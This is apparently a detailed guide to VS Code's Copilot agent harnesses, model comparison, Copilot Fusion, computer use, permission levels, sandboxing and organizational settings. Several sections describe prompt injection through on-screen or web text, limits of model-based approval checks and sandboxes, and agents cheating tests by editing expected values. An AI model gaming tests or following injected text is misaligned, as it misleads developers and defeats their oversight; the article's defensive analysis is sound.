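The users also asked Microsoft to finish support for developers' own model accounts before removing the Local harness. The Local harness lets developers enter an API key, a credential for buying model use directly from a provider, or connect a model that runs on their own computer. The Copilot harness supports both only experimentally. Cornelißen expects this to affect teams in Germany, Austria and Switzerland that avoid cloud models or GitHub accounts for privacy reasons.

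The word "Local" has probably added to the confusion. It refers to the harness, not the model, so a Local session can still send code to a model in a data center. The Copilot harness also runs on the developer's machine unless they choose another environment, so changing harnesses doesn't move a project's files to the cloud. But a team that keeps its prompts away from cloud models might have to rely on an unfinished feature after the change.

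Microsoft has started to offer some alternatives, including an experimental option in version 1.143 to run one Copilot model, MAI Code 1.1 Flash, on the developer's device. This option doesn't let developers run local models of their choice. Cornelißen's simplest suggestion is Cline, an extension that adds its own agent to VS Code and works with API keys and local models without Copilot. A team that switched to Cline could keep using VS Code but would have to set up its agent customizations again.

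### The Claude and Codex harnesses

Developers who want to stay with VS Code's built-in choices can also use the harnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| | Copilot | Claude | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software behind it | Copilot SDK | Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK | OpenAI's Codex extension, or an experimental Agent Host integration |
| In the menu by default | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ways to pay for models | Copilot plan; own API key (experimental) | Copilot plan or own Claude key | With the Agent Host integration, Copilot Pro+ or a ChatGPT account |
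| When an organization manages Copilot's settings | Available, within the organization's rules | Off unless an administrator permits it | Off unless an administrator permits it |

The Claude harness reads Claude's project configuration, so it suits a team that has already set up its repository for Claude Code. In version 1.133 and later, developers can switch between a Copilot subscription and their own Claude key within one conversation, as GitHub announced in August. The model they select determines who bills them for the next turn. They can use the Claude harness without signing in to GitHub, though that is experimental.

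Codex takes more setup. A developer can install OpenAI's extension or turn on the experimental integration, but each window shows only one of the two. A free ChatGPT account is enough for the integration, while access through Copilot requires the Pro+ plan.

The last row of the table reflects a recent rule change. One page of Microsoft's documentation says managed settings disable both harnesses, while another, *Understand agent harnesses*, adds that an administrator can explicitly permit them. Both may therefore disappear from the menu for a developer whose company manages Copilot, even if the developer has a personal Claude key or ChatGPT account. Claude and GPT models can still be available in the Copilot harness.

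Anthropic and OpenAI could have an advantage because each can design a harness around its own models, while Microsoft has to support models from several companies. But Microsoft works with the model companies before each release to adapt its prompts and tools. VS Code's computer use and Copilot connectors work only in Microsoft's harness, so developers who pick Claude or Codex can't use some of what GitHub announced at Universe. Teams can use VS Code's comparison feature to test the harnesses against each other.

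Developers can also use different harnesses for the nested conversations in one session. Microsoft added this option in version 1.145, through the setting `chat.agentHost.multipleChatProviders.enabled`. Before that, every nested conversation had to use its parent's harness.

For example, the shop might want larger discounts for larger orders. Copilot writes a plan, and the developer opens a nested chat with Claude to check it for mistakes. Claude might find that the plan doesn't cover an order of exactly $100. Because the nested chat starts blank, the developer has to give Claude the plan by pasting it or pointing to a file. Starting blank can help, because a reviewer that hasn't read Copilot's reasoning may be less likely to accept its assumptions.

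Each chat has its own model and permission settings, so making Copilot ask before every command doesn't make Claude do the same. A developer who wants Claude only to review the plan should check that chat's permissions before sending the first prompt.

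## Comparing models and letting Copilot choose them

After choosing a harness, a developer must choose a model. Copilot offers models from several companies at very different prices, and a model worth its price for redesigning a checkout page may be a waste of money for fixing a typo. VS Code now has two features that help. In a model comparison, several models attempt the same task and the developer picks a result. Copilot Fusion lets Copilot make the choice.

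### One prompt, several attempts

Suppose the shop wants to let customers use a $20 coupon on top of the 10% discount. The developer starts a new session in the Agents window, selects "Compare Models" in the model picker and chooses two or more models. The attempts can use different harnesses, such as Copilot, Claude Code and Codex, and different reasoning levels, which control how much a model reasons before it acts. One prompt then starts all the attempts at the same time.

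Each attempt runs in its own session and worktree, and the developer can open any attempt's changes while the others are still working.

The developer can compare the results alone or have another model act as the Judge. According to Releasebot's copy of the 1.143 notes, the Judge recommends one attempt and produces a scorecard showing the time and tokens each attempt used, the Judge's reasons, and any evidence that the solution works. If the developer selects "Synthesize", an agent builds on the recommended attempt and adds ideas from the others. VS Code never starts this step by itself, so a developer who is happy with one attempt doesn't pay for it.

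In the coupon example, one agent might apply the discount first, so a $200 order falls to $180 and then to $160. Another might apply the coupon first, which gives $180 and then $162. Each agent writes tests for its own version, and both sets pass. The Judge can identify the cleaner code, but its recommendation on which reduction to apply first is a guess, because the prompt didn't specify. The comparison still helps, because a developer who saw only one attempt might not have noticed there was a choice.

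The feature works only for new sessions in the Agents window, and not in Dev Containers. In a chat without a project folder, the developer can run several attempts but can't use a Judge or Synthesize. In a repository with no commits, each attempt starts from a snapshot of the working files, excluding ignored files.

A single comparison is weak evidence about which model is better in general, because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. When GitHub analyzed its own harness, it treated harnesses with small differences in results as effectively equal because those differences fell within this variation. A team choosing a default model would learn more from comparing models on ten typical tasks than on one.

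### How far to trust the Judge

Hongchao Jiang and colleagues tested 26 models as judges of code in *CodeJudgeBench*, a 2025 benchmark. Models that reasoned before answering did much better than those that didn't, but all the models were inconsistent. Swapping the order of two solutions could substantially change a judge's accuracy in choosing between them. Judges did better when they compared two solutions directly, which is closer to how VS Code uses them, than when they scored each one separately. The models in the study are more than a year old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes, but a recommendation between close attempts could still depend on their order.

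A passing test doesn't settle the matter either, since an agent can cheat to make it pass, for example by changing the expected price in the shop's test from $180 to $200. Agents can also cheat in other ways, such as looking up the solution. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives no credit for an otherwise successful attempt that broke the rules, according to its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*. A developer who relies on the scorecard should at least check whether the winning attempt changed any existing tests.

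Using more than one judge may help if each catches bugs that the others miss. GitHub rebuilt Copilot's code review around several independent AI reviewers and says the new version finds more bugs with fewer false alarms, according to Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026). However, GitHub is describing its own product, and reviewing one pull request is a different task from ranking three.

### HydraFusion's three workflows

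Copilot Fusion began as a research preview called HydraFusion, which GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* (2026) introduced on September 4. The preview came first to Copilot CLI, then to VS Code at the end of the month. Copilot's existing Auto option picked one model for each request. HydraFusion could also have several models work on the same request, using one of three workflows.

In the Single workflow, one model does the whole task. This would suit fixing the shop's mistaken "less than", since a second model would add cost but little benefit.

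In the Cascade workflow, a cheaper model makes the first attempt, and a stronger model takes over if the result fails a quality gate. GitHub's diagram of the released version shows a judge model at the gate and the stronger model starting over, so the developer pays for both attempts.

In the Critique workflow, one model writes a draft, a second reviews it, and the first revises it once. HydraFusion took its critic from a different model family, so a GPT model might review a Claude model's work. Models from one company may miss the same errors, and a critic from another company is more likely to catch them.

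The critic sees the work in a separate context and has no tools, so it can't damage the repository, but it also can't run the code. If a draft of the coupon feature fails only when two customers use the same coupon at once, the critic has to find the problem by reading the draft. The drafting model works in the normal agent loop, so it can run tests.

HydraFusion used scores for what a task required, such as reasoning, debugging or tool use, to choose the simplest workflow that it predicted would do the job. It also set time limits for each step and added up the cost of every model call, including retries. It was designed not to apply a patch if the workflow failed its checks or the developer canceled it.

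GitHub recommended the preview for large, well-defined tasks that a developer could describe in one prompt, and planned to work on longer conversations next. Those are harder for a system that switches models, partly because of caching. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. If Copilot changes models after an hour of work on the shop, the new model has no cache of the conversation and may have to read all of it at full price.

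### Copilot Fusion at general availability

On the first day of Universe, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot Fusion, which combines HydraFusion with Auto, was generally available. Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, called it "an orchestration engine at runtime" in an interview for *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance* (Franzen, 2026).

Developers select Copilot Fusion in the same menu as the individual models, then choose one of three levels. Standard gives priority to versatile models for everyday coding, High to more capable models for difficult tasks, and Max to the strongest models. A simple request at Max can still go to a single model, because the level doesn't determine the workflow. All Copilot plans include Fusion, but the High and Max levels require a Pro+, Max, Business or Enterprise plan.

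GitHub's diagram of the slightly changed Critique workflow shows that the critic can approve a draft without a revision. Developers can hover over the effort level below a response to see which models worked on it.

Fusion can use only the models an organization allows, so a company that blocks Anthropic's models uses a different mix of models from the one benchmarked. GitHub also changes the selection. On November 17, GitHub (2026) added Claude Sonnet 5.5 to Max, GPT-6.1 Terra to High and Microsoft's MAI-Code-2 to Standard. The same update brought Fusion to github.com, Microsoft's Visual Studio and test versions of GitHub Mobile. A developer who liked the results in October may therefore be using a different mix by December without having changed any settings.

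### When a Cascade saves money

A Cascade is cheaper than using the stronger model every time only if the gate accepts enough of the cheaper model's drafts. Let *a* be the cost of a draft, *g* the cost of the gate, *b* the cost of the stronger model, and *p* the share of drafts that the gate accepts. The average cost of a task is:

`a + g + (1 − p)b`

The prices in this example are invented. A draft costs $0.10, the gate $0.02 and the stronger model $0.60. If the gate accepts 70% of drafts, the average cost is:

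`$0.10 + $0.02 + 0.30 × $0.60 = $0.30`

That is half the $0.60 price of going straight to the stronger model. If the gate accepts only 20% of drafts, the average cost rises to $0.60 and the saving disappears. Below 20%, the developer pays more than the stronger model alone would cost, because Copilot discards most of the drafts. Any task that escalates costs $0.72 and takes longer than starting with the stronger model.

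The formula leaves out quality. Suppose the gate accepts 70 of 100 drafts, and five of those 70 are wrong. The developer gets those five mistakes even if the stronger model would have avoided them. A less strict gate accepts more drafts, which makes the Cascade look cheaper, so a cost figure for Fusion means little without a success rate.

A model comparison costs more because every attempt runs to the end. With invented prices again, three attempts might cost $0.60, $0.40 and $0.10. The Judge has to read all three, so it might cost $0.15, and the synthesis might cost $0.25:

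`$0.60 + $0.40 + $0.10 + $0.15 + $0.25 = $1.50`

GitHub charges one cent per AI credit, according to its *How model pricing works*, so the comparison would use 150 credits and the average Cascade would use 30. $1.50 is very little for a decision that will affect the shop for years, and the developer's time reading three solutions probably costs far more. The comparison is hard to justify for routine fixes.

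### GitHub's own benchmarks

GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* reports results on three sets of coding tasks. In TerminalBench 2.1, agents complete long tasks in a terminal, and in DeepSWE, they make changes across large codebases. GitHub built the third, CheckpointBench, from real multi-turn Copilot sessions. Every configuration had the same tools, limits, price assumptions and grading. GitHub measured the share of tasks that an agent verifiably solved and included every model call in the cost.

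HydraFusion was 36% to 67% cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It solved more tasks on TerminalBench and slightly fewer on the other two benchmarks.

These figures probably overstate HydraFusion's performance a little. GitHub tuned HydraFusion repeatedly on the same three benchmarks and published the results of the best configuration. It used an automated search to set the rules for choosing models and workflows. Such a search can find rules that fit quirks of the test tasks but don't carry over to other work. HydraFusion did best on TerminalBench 2.1, which GitHub itself described as relatively saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best systems well.

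All the models ran at medium reasoning, so the tests don't show how HydraFusion would have compared with Opus 5 at a higher setting. GitHub also used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a baseline, but its summary table gives only the differences from Opus 5. Developers who want to spend less can choose a cheaper model, so they would learn more from a comparison with the best single model at HydraFusion's price.

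### Tests outside GitHub

Artificial Analysis tested the released version of Fusion at its Max level on the first day of Universe. Fusion scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, an average of three benchmark scores, and Claude Code with Opus 5.5 scored 62 (*GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models*, 2026). Fusion cost $5.59 per task, and Claude Code cost $11.42.

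The overall scores are close, but the results on individual tests differ more. Fusion narrowly led on the terminal tasks with 71. On FrontierCode, which tests changes to software projects, it scored 51 to Claude Code's 56. It also lagged on questions about existing code, with 57. For a team that mostly changes a large existing codebase, the FrontierCode result is therefore more relevant than the index.

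Fusion used 7.2 million tokens per task, about half as many as Claude Code. Much of the saving came from using fewer tokens, not only from sending work to cheaper models. But the two systems used different harnesses, so part of the difference could come from Copilot's harness. Testing Opus 5.5 alone in that harness would help separate the harness's effect from Fusion's.

Devin Fusion, another product that combines models, also scored 62, the same as Claude Code, but cost 30% less, at $8.00 per task. Fusion was the cheapest of the three.

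The table sets these results beside the September ones and a later result from a public leaderboard.

| Test | Published by | Compared with | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.1, September | GitHub | Opus 5 | 67% lower | 4.9 points higher |
| DeepSWE, September | GitHub | Opus 5 | 36% lower | 1.5 points lower |
| CheckpointBench, September | GitHub | Opus 5 | 65% lower | 0.1 points lower |
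| Coding Agent Index v2.0, October | Artificial Analysis | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 51% lower | 2 points lower |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1, November | GitHub, from a public leaderboard | Opus 5.5 | 57% lower | 5.4 points higher |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1, November | GitHub, from a public leaderboard | Claude Fable 5.2 | 88% lower | 5.4 points higher |

The last two rows describe the same result for Fusion Max. The last row shows a larger saving because Fable 5.2 cost about 3.6 times as much as Opus 5.5, so a company can make a system look cheaper by comparing it with a more expensive model. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has only 66 tasks, so a lead of 5.4 points is a difference of fewer than four tasks.

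Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has promoted savings of up to 77%. Franzen traces that number to GitHub's own DeepSWE tests, where it was the largest saving, not the average. GitHub also says Fusion took about 40% less time than Claude Code in the October index, but Artificial Analysis didn't include times in its article.

By early December, Fusion Max led a revised version of the index. It still scored 60, ahead of Google's Antigravity CLI using Gemini 4 Neon at 59 and Claude Code using Fable 5.2 at 58, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *GitHub Copilot Fusion登顶AI编程智能体榜，任务成本最高降67%* (2026). Fusion Max cost an average of $4.13 per task, compared with $12.61 for Claude Code with Opus 5.5. The index had changed, so the drop from $5.59 doesn't necessarily mean Fusion had become cheaper to use.

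The one-point lead is too small to mean much, because solving two more of the 66 terminal tasks in all three attempts would raise the revised index by one point. The difference in cost is much larger and has appeared in every test so far. Fusion Max seems to perform nearly as well as the best single models for about half the price or less, at least on benchmark tasks. Artificial Analysis tested Fusion in Copilot CLI and only at the Max level, so the results are little evidence of how Standard performs, and Standard is the only level that Pro subscribers can use.

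### Whether several models beat the best one

A combination of models can score higher than its best member because the models differ or because it gets a second try. The distinction matters for Fusion because a developer could get a second try from one model without orchestration.

OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies, tested the idea on research questions in June 2026. halfmoon-mind's *Mixing Multiple Models for a Better Output* summarizes the results. Claude Fable 5 scored 65.3% alone and 69.0% when a judge model merged its answers with those of GPT-5.5. But Claude Opus 4.8 gained more, rising from 58.8% to 65.5%, when OpenRouter paired it with itself.

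Combining a strong model with weaker ones can even make the result worse. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, a 2025 paper, found that merging several answers from one strong model generally worked better than mixing in answers from weaker ones, according to a developer's post on Hugging Face. Methods that merge every answer run this risk. A Cascade avoids it because the stronger model starts again without using the draft. Synthesize is more exposed because it deliberately takes ideas from the losing attempts.

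The evidence on code is thinner. LiteLLM, which makes software for calling models from different providers, tested one model and then a combination of models on the same 21 terminal tasks. LiteLLM's *Model Fusion* reports that the single model solved nine and the combination 14. The combination solved six tasks that the single model had failed, but ran out of time on one that the single model had solved. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about one time in eight, so the test is encouraging but far from conclusive.

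Sakana, a Japanese AI company, sells a more elaborate system called Fugu. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on Terminal Bench 2.1, and its larger version beat every available model on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, according to *Fugu blends models task by task*. Sakana hasn't disclosed how Fugu coordinates its models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain comes from combining them.

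These systems usually get better results by using more computation. OpenRouter's panel of expensive models beat Fable 5 on the research questions but cost about twice as much, according to a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Its panel of cheap models roughly matched Fable 5 at half the cost. Fusion's results look more like the cheap panel's, with a similar score for less money.

In June, the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, released a similar feature and wrote that its quality still needed a larger public evaluation against single models (vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026)). Fusion still needs such an evaluation too. The most useful missing test would compare it with one strong model that reviews and revises its own work at the same total cost.

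### What users report

GitHub's launch announcement quotes Hari Pokhrel, an engineer at AT&T, who says Fusion Standard has made the company's token use more efficient. AT&T's developers used to switch to an expensive model for a hard task and forget to switch back. Preventing this would plausibly save money, and it requires only good routing, not collaboration between models. But GitHub chose the quotation, and it contains no figures.

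Early users of HydraFusion mostly wanted it in more programs, according to GitHub (2026). When GitHub brought the preview to VS Code, it also added more frequent progress updates, partly to show that HydraFusion was still working during long tasks, which some users had presumably been unable to tell. A developer can watch a single model read and edit files, but if a second model reviews the work without showing any progress, HydraFusion can appear to have crashed.

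Some programmers who discussed the launch on Hacker News (2026) were not convinced that more coordination helps. One had built an agent that acts directly and delegates only when necessary, and found it much faster with little loss of quality. Another argued that benchmarks should compare the complete systems people use, since nobody works with a bare model. By that standard, the comparison between Fusion and Claude Code is fair, though it can't isolate which part of Fusion accounts for its performance. Neither a few comments nor a customer quotation is good evidence of what most users think.

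### The end of the discount, and models outside GitHub's billing

From launch through November 30, GitHub gave paid subscribers 30% off model costs when they used Fusion. GitHub announced no extension or replacement in its November 17 update, so developers will probably pay the standard rates from December 1. Work that cost $0.70 with the discount would then cost $1.00, an increase of 43%.

The discount could also hide poor routing. In the invented Cascade example, a task that escalates costs $0.72 at standard rates, more than the $0.60 for using the stronger model directly. With the 30% discount, it cost about $0.50, so Fusion would have been cheaper in November even if every draft had failed. A team that adopted it based on November's bills should check again with December's.

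Some users may still get a smaller discount. GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals* lists a 10% discount for paid subscribers who use Auto, but it isn't clear whether this applies to Fusion, which now includes Auto's method of choosing models.

Developers can also avoid GitHub's model charges by using their own API key or an on-device model, though both options are still experimental in the Copilot harness. An OpenAI key also works with Voice Mode, which lets developers talk to VS Code while an agent works. By default, Voice Mode sends OpenAI a short briefing that includes session titles and summaries of responses. The on-device option uses no AI credits, but it needs an NVIDIA graphics processor with at least 96 GB of memory, far more than most laptops have. With that hardware, developers can let Auto send suitable requests to the local model and the rest to the cloud, so this setting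 doesn't suit anyone who chose the local model to keep code off other companies' servers.

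## Computer use and the approval of agent actions

Before Universe, Copilot's agents in VS Code worked mostly in files, terminals and the built-in browser. Computer use also lets them operate desktop programs, where a mistake may not show up in the list of changed files. Developers therefore have more reason to care about which actions an agent can take without approval.

### Giving an agent the desktop

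Suppose the shop prints invoices from an old accounting program that has no web version and no terminal commands. The website now charges $180 for a $200 order, and the developer wants to know whether the invoice shows the same total. GitHub says that with computer use, Copilot can read the program's window, click its controls and edit its text. It looks at the window, enters a test order, and looks again to read the total. For web pages, Microsoft recommends the browser tools instead.

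Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* gives the setup steps. The developer turns on `chat.agentHost.computerUse.enabled`, restarts VS Code and starts a new Copilot chat on their own computer. VS Code downloads the necessary plugin on first use. The developer then types `/computer on`, or waits for the agent to ask when a task needs computer use. On macOS, they must also grant system permissions.

Copilot may then ask for access to particular apps. Turning on computer use is a separate, broader decision that carries over to other chats and to Copilot CLI on the same computer until the developer types `/computer off`. Someone who turns it on for an invoice on Monday could forget that an agent in the terminal can still use it on Thursday. In its instructions, Microsoft describes only this activation as shared and doesn't explain whether Copilot CLI also inherits access to each app, so it's worth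 reading the requests in both programs.

In Autopilot, Copilot doesn't offer to turn on computer use, so the developer has to type the command. This is a sensible precaution, because Autopilot answers questions on the developer's behalf and could otherwise approve its own request.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer similar features. According to OpenAI, macOS permissions let the Codex agent see and operate apps, while separate approvals determine which apps it may use. Developers can choose "Always allow" for an app and later remove it from the list of allowed apps. Anthropic describes computer use in Claude Code's terminal program as a research preview for macOS. It requires a Pro or Max plan and isn't available on Team or Enterprise plans.

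Copilot's version of computer use doesn't work on remote or cloud hosts, so a developer who wants to keep the agent away from their email can't start the session on a spare machine from the Agents window. They would have to install VS Code on that machine and use it there.

### Mistakes and hostile text on the screen

Microsoft's release notes and instructions give no success rate for computer use, and even a high rate for single actions can leave a long task unreliable. For an invented example, suppose an invoice takes 30 clicks and entries, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If it never notices a mistake, the chance of a correct invoice is:

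`0.99^30 ≈ 0.74`

An agent that checks its work will do better because it can correct a wrong entry, but it can't take back an invoice it has already sent to a customer. The shop could first try the agent on twenty test orders in a copy of its accounts and count the errors.

Text in a window can also contain a prompt injection. The accounting program might display a note that a customer typed at checkout, and the agent has to read the window to do its job. The browser has the same problem, but a desktop may also have private messages, bank details or a password manager open. Microsoft advises developers to keep sensitive content out of application windows and to review what the agent asks to use. It doesn't publish measurements of how often hostile text misleads Copilot on the desktop. Even a low rate would matter, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

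The Copilot harness also lacks the Local harness's separate review of web pages. Once a developer approves contacting a site, the model can use the page without another approval prompt, according to VS Code's security guide.

### Manual permissions

Developers choose one of three permission levels from a menu at the chat box, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Autopilot is in a separate menu because it is now an agent mode in the Copilot harness.

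| Choice | Calls that run without a prompt | What else to know |
|---|---|---|
| Manual permissions | Many read-only commands, plus calls that a rule or an earlier approval allows | The default |
| Assisted permissions | Calls that a model approves as low-risk | Not available in worktrees |
| Allow all | Every call | Always used in worktrees |
| Autopilot | Every call, according to Microsoft's permissions guide | Also answers questions and retries after errors |

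Manual permissions requires approval for only some actions. The agent can usually list the shop's files without asking, but it needs approval to delete one with `rm`.

The developer can approve a call once or save a broader approval. For example, they can approve all commands that start with `npm run build`, either for the current session or permanently. An approval for a website covers only that exact host, so allowing `https://example.com` doesn't allow its subdomains. File approvals can cover one file or a whole repository, and the developer approves reading and editing separately. A remote host keeps its own approvals, so choosing "Always Allow" there doesn't change the settings on the laptop.

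Developers can also write rules for which terminal commands run without a prompt. If the agent joins two commands, such as one that checks Git's status and one that deletes a folder, the rules must allow both. However, VS Code can misread a complicated or disguised command. It also analyzes commands for the zsh and fish shells as if they were written for bash, so it can miss differences in syntax. Microsoft calls automatic approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

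In the Copilot harness, a rule that always requires approval may have no effect, because the harness can approve a read-only or sandboxed command before it checks the rules. A developer who has written a list of commands that require approval should test it in this harness.

### Assisted permissions

Assisted permissions is available only in Copilot harness sessions. A model rates the risk of each tool call before the harness runs it. If the rating is low, the call runs without a prompt. If the rating is higher or the risk is uncertain, the developer has to decide whether to allow the call.

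Suppose the agent fixes the discount function, runs the tests and then tries to delete the test database. The model might approve the first two calls and ask the developer to approve the third. The developer may want the database deleted, but the prompt gives them a chance to check that the command names the right database.

Assisted permissions requires "Folder isolation", according to Releasebot's copy of the release notes. Despite its name, this option has the agent work directly in the project's current folder. If the agent works in a separate worktree instead, Copilot always uses Allow all.

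Microsoft warns that the risk assessment can make mistakes, but its release notes and documentation don't give an error rate. Developers would need two rates to judge it: how often the model stops harmless calls and how often it approves harmful ones. In this invented example, the agent makes 200 calls, of which four are harmful. The check flags 5% of the harmless calls and 90% of the harmful ones:

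`harmless calls flagged: 196 × 0.05 = 9.8`

`harmful calls flagged: 4 × 0.90 = 3.6`

`harmful calls approved: 4 × 0.10 = 0.4`

In a session of this kind, the developer sees about 13 prompts instead of as many as 200, and on average 0.4 harmful calls run without a prompt. If the check's mistakes are independent, at least one harmful call runs without a prompt in about 34% of these sessions.

These figures assume that the developer rejects every harmful call the check flags. If they catch only 90% of those, the average number that run rises to 0.76:

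`4 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.76`

A developer who read all 200 calls would have to catch 81% of the harmful ones to do equally well. Some people could do that for an afternoon, but someone who approves hundreds of calls every day seems much less likely to. This is the best argument for having a model review calls first.

The result depends heavily on how rare harmful calls are. Suppose four calls are still harmful, but out of 20,000 instead of 200. With the same error rates, the developer would get about 1,000 false alarms and fewer than four real warnings. Only about one prompt in 280 would concern a harmful call, and the developer would probably start approving prompts without reading them. For an agent that rarely does anything dangerous, the check needs a false-alarm rate far below 5%.

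The check's mistakes may also coincide with the agent's. Microsoft doesn't say how much of the conversation the model receives when it assesses a call. If the model receives the same hostile web page that misled the agent, the page might mislead it too. If it receives only the command, it might not detect that the developer asked for something quite different. Tests on ordinary commands alone wouldn't measure either problem.

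### Allow all and Autopilot

With Allow all, every tool call runs without confirmation. A developer can also type `/yolo` to get this for one session, or turn on automatic approval for every project in the settings.

Worktree sessions always use Allow all, so an agent with its own folder can act without asking permission. It could, for example, change the shop's live database. The developer from earlier who gives agents A and B a worktree each would get no permission prompts from either. Model comparisons also use a worktree for each attempt, so the same presumably applies there.

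Autopilot also answers the agent's questions that would otherwise stop the work. But if the agent asks whether to apply a coupon before or after a 10% discount, the automatic answer may be wrong, and the rest of the night's work may depend on it.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how Autopilot affects permissions. Its permissions guide describes Autopilot as approving every tool call, like Allow all, but according to VS Code's security guide, Autopilot in Copilot sessions "controls continued work, not the permission level". Under the second description, an agent in Autopilot could still stop for approval. Developers should check both menus before leaving an agent unattended.

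An experimental option called Advanced Autopilot uses a second model, which is small and fast, to determine when the work is finished. After each turn, this model compares the result with the original request and guides the next turn if something is missing. This could prevent an agent from stopping too early, but it could also keep the agent spending credits on a task it can't complete if the second model doesn't detect the problem.

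### What a sandbox restricts

Permissions determine whether an agent can start an action without asking for approval, while a sandbox limits what a running command can reach. GitHub (2026) introduced local sandboxes for Copilot in public preview in June and included them in the standard Copilot subscription.

Suppose one of the shop's code libraries contains malicious code that runs during the tests and tries to copy the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. The developer approved the tests, so another approval prompt wouldn't help. With the right restrictions, the operating system blocks the test process from reading the keys. These restrictions also apply to any programs the test starts, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*.

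The sandbox doesn't block outgoing network connections by default. Unless the developer restricts the network separately, the malicious library could still send any files it can read, such as the shop's own code, to a stranger's server. Typing `/sandbox policy` in a Copilot session shows which limits apply. It's worth checking these before relying on the sandbox, since the harness may approve sandboxed commands without a prompt.

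Version 1.143 also included a way to protect credentials by giving a sandboxed tool a placeholder instead of a real access token. When the tool contacts an approved service, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request. A malicious library that steals the placeholder can't use it elsewhere, though the library might still be able to misuse the approved service while it runs.

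Terminal sandboxing doesn't cover Copilot's built-in file tools, which have their own permission checks, or the desktop apps that an agent uses. The accounting program runs under the developer's account, so it keeps its normal access to files and the network when the agent clicks its buttons. If the developer let the agent use a separate terminal app, commands typed there would presumably also run outside the sandbox. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for Codex, where sandbox settings apply to files and shell commands, and app approvals apply to desktop programs.

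Sandboxing is in preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows, where GitHub says it requires a recent version of Windows 11 with certain updates. If a company requires a sandbox and a developer's machine can't run one, VS Code blocks terminal commands. Since version 1.145, it has also shown the reason, such as a missing program.

Version 1.145 made one exception to the file limits, for files that a developer attaches from outside the project. A sandboxed agent can read such a file for the rest of the session but can't change it. The company's list of readable folders takes precedence, so an administrator can block this access.

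### Whether fewer prompts make agents safer

Microsoft gives approval fatigue as one reason for sandboxing. People who repeatedly approve commands may stop reading them, especially in long sessions. Microsoft cites no measurements, but this is plausible. A developer who has approved fifty harmless test runs is unlikely to read the fifty-first closely, and could miss a second command that the agent has added at the end of the line.

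Fewer approval prompts would also help people who run remote agents, which can sit idle overnight until someone approves an action, and phone users, who have to judge long commands on a small screen.

The main argument against fewer prompts is that some actions are hard or impossible to undo. Restoring the shop's files doesn't recall an email or reverse a refund. If an agent publishes a wrong price, customers may order before anyone notices. A developer reading the prompt might recognize that the agent is about to change the live site, but a model assessing the command might be unable to tell the live site from a test copy.

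Reducing prompts can also change how developers behave. If the remaining prompts are nearly always for harmless actions, developers may approve those by habit too. After a week without prompts, they may conclude that the agent is safe, when the check may have missed something. VS Code's security guide warns against treating fewer prompts as evidence that an agent's actions are safe.

Whether an agent needs approval should therefore depend on how much damage the action could do. For the shop, it makes sense to let an agent edit and test code freely inside a well-configured sandbox, but require a person to approve refunds and changes to the live site. The safest way to enforce that approval is to withhold the credentials those actions need. An agent without the password can't issue a refund through that account even if it follows the hostile text, whereas an approval prompt offers no protection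 if the developer accepts it without reading.

### Permission settings for organizations

Companies can limit which permission levels their developers use. In June, GitHub introduced a setting that stops VS Code and Copilot CLI from automatically skipping prompts (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026). In July, GitHub (2026) extended its managed settings to the Copilot desktop app and the cloud agent, so that developers couldn't avoid a rule by switching to either.

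Version 1.144 added separate control over assisted permissions. This configuration blocks both assisted permissions and Allow all:

`"disableAssistedPermissionsMode": true`

`"disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"`

Both lines go in the `permissions` part of the company's settings file. The blocked levels stay visible in the menu with an explanation, so developers can see that their company has turned them off.

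An administrator can also choose the default level for new sessions, but if that default is assisted permissions, a developer can still switch to Allow all unless the company blocks it. Microsoft's documentation says worktree sessions always use Allow all, so it's unclear what happens to them when a company blocks that level. A company that does so should test these sessions before it tells developers to run several agents at once.

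Settings can come from several places, including device-management software, GitHub's servers and a file on the computer. For most settings, VS Code uses the source with the highest priority, starting with device management, according to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*. When the setting is a list of actions to allow, deny or ask about, VS Code instead combines the lists and applies the stricter result, so a developer's personal rule can't cancel the company's.

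Older VS Code policies may not fully apply in the Copilot harness. For example, even if a company's policy excludes a tool from automatic approval, the harness may still run some of that tool's calls without asking anyone. The Claude and Codex harnesses can't enforce a company's Copilot permission and sandbox rules, so if an administrator permits either harness, its sessions run without those rules.

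To limit computer use, an organization can restrict the tools available to agents. VS Code also has a policy that turns off agent plugins, which might block computer use because it comes as a plugin. An administrator can test this by asking an agent to do something harmless, such as read a blank document in a desktop app. Microsoft recommends this kind of test for managed settings in general, and advises checking what the agent did instead of relying on its reply. The command "Developer: Policy Diagnostics" shows which settings are in effect and where they came from.

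## Connectors, the customization marketplace and administrators' controls

Permission settings limit what an agent may do with the tools it already has. Connectors and plugins add tools, many of them from people outside both Microsoft and the developer's company.

### Reading a Slack discussion

A Copilot connector is an MCP server that GitHub manages for a service such as Slack or Notion. Suppose the shop's staff agreed in Slack to subtract coupons after applying the 10% discount, and the developer wants the agent to read that discussion before it changes the code.

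To connect Slack, a developer opens the "Browse" page in VS Code, chooses "Copilot Connectors" from the source menu and selects "Connect" next to Slack. They then authorize the connection in a browser, according to Releasebot's copy of the 1.144 notes. They don't have to install a program or edit a configuration file.

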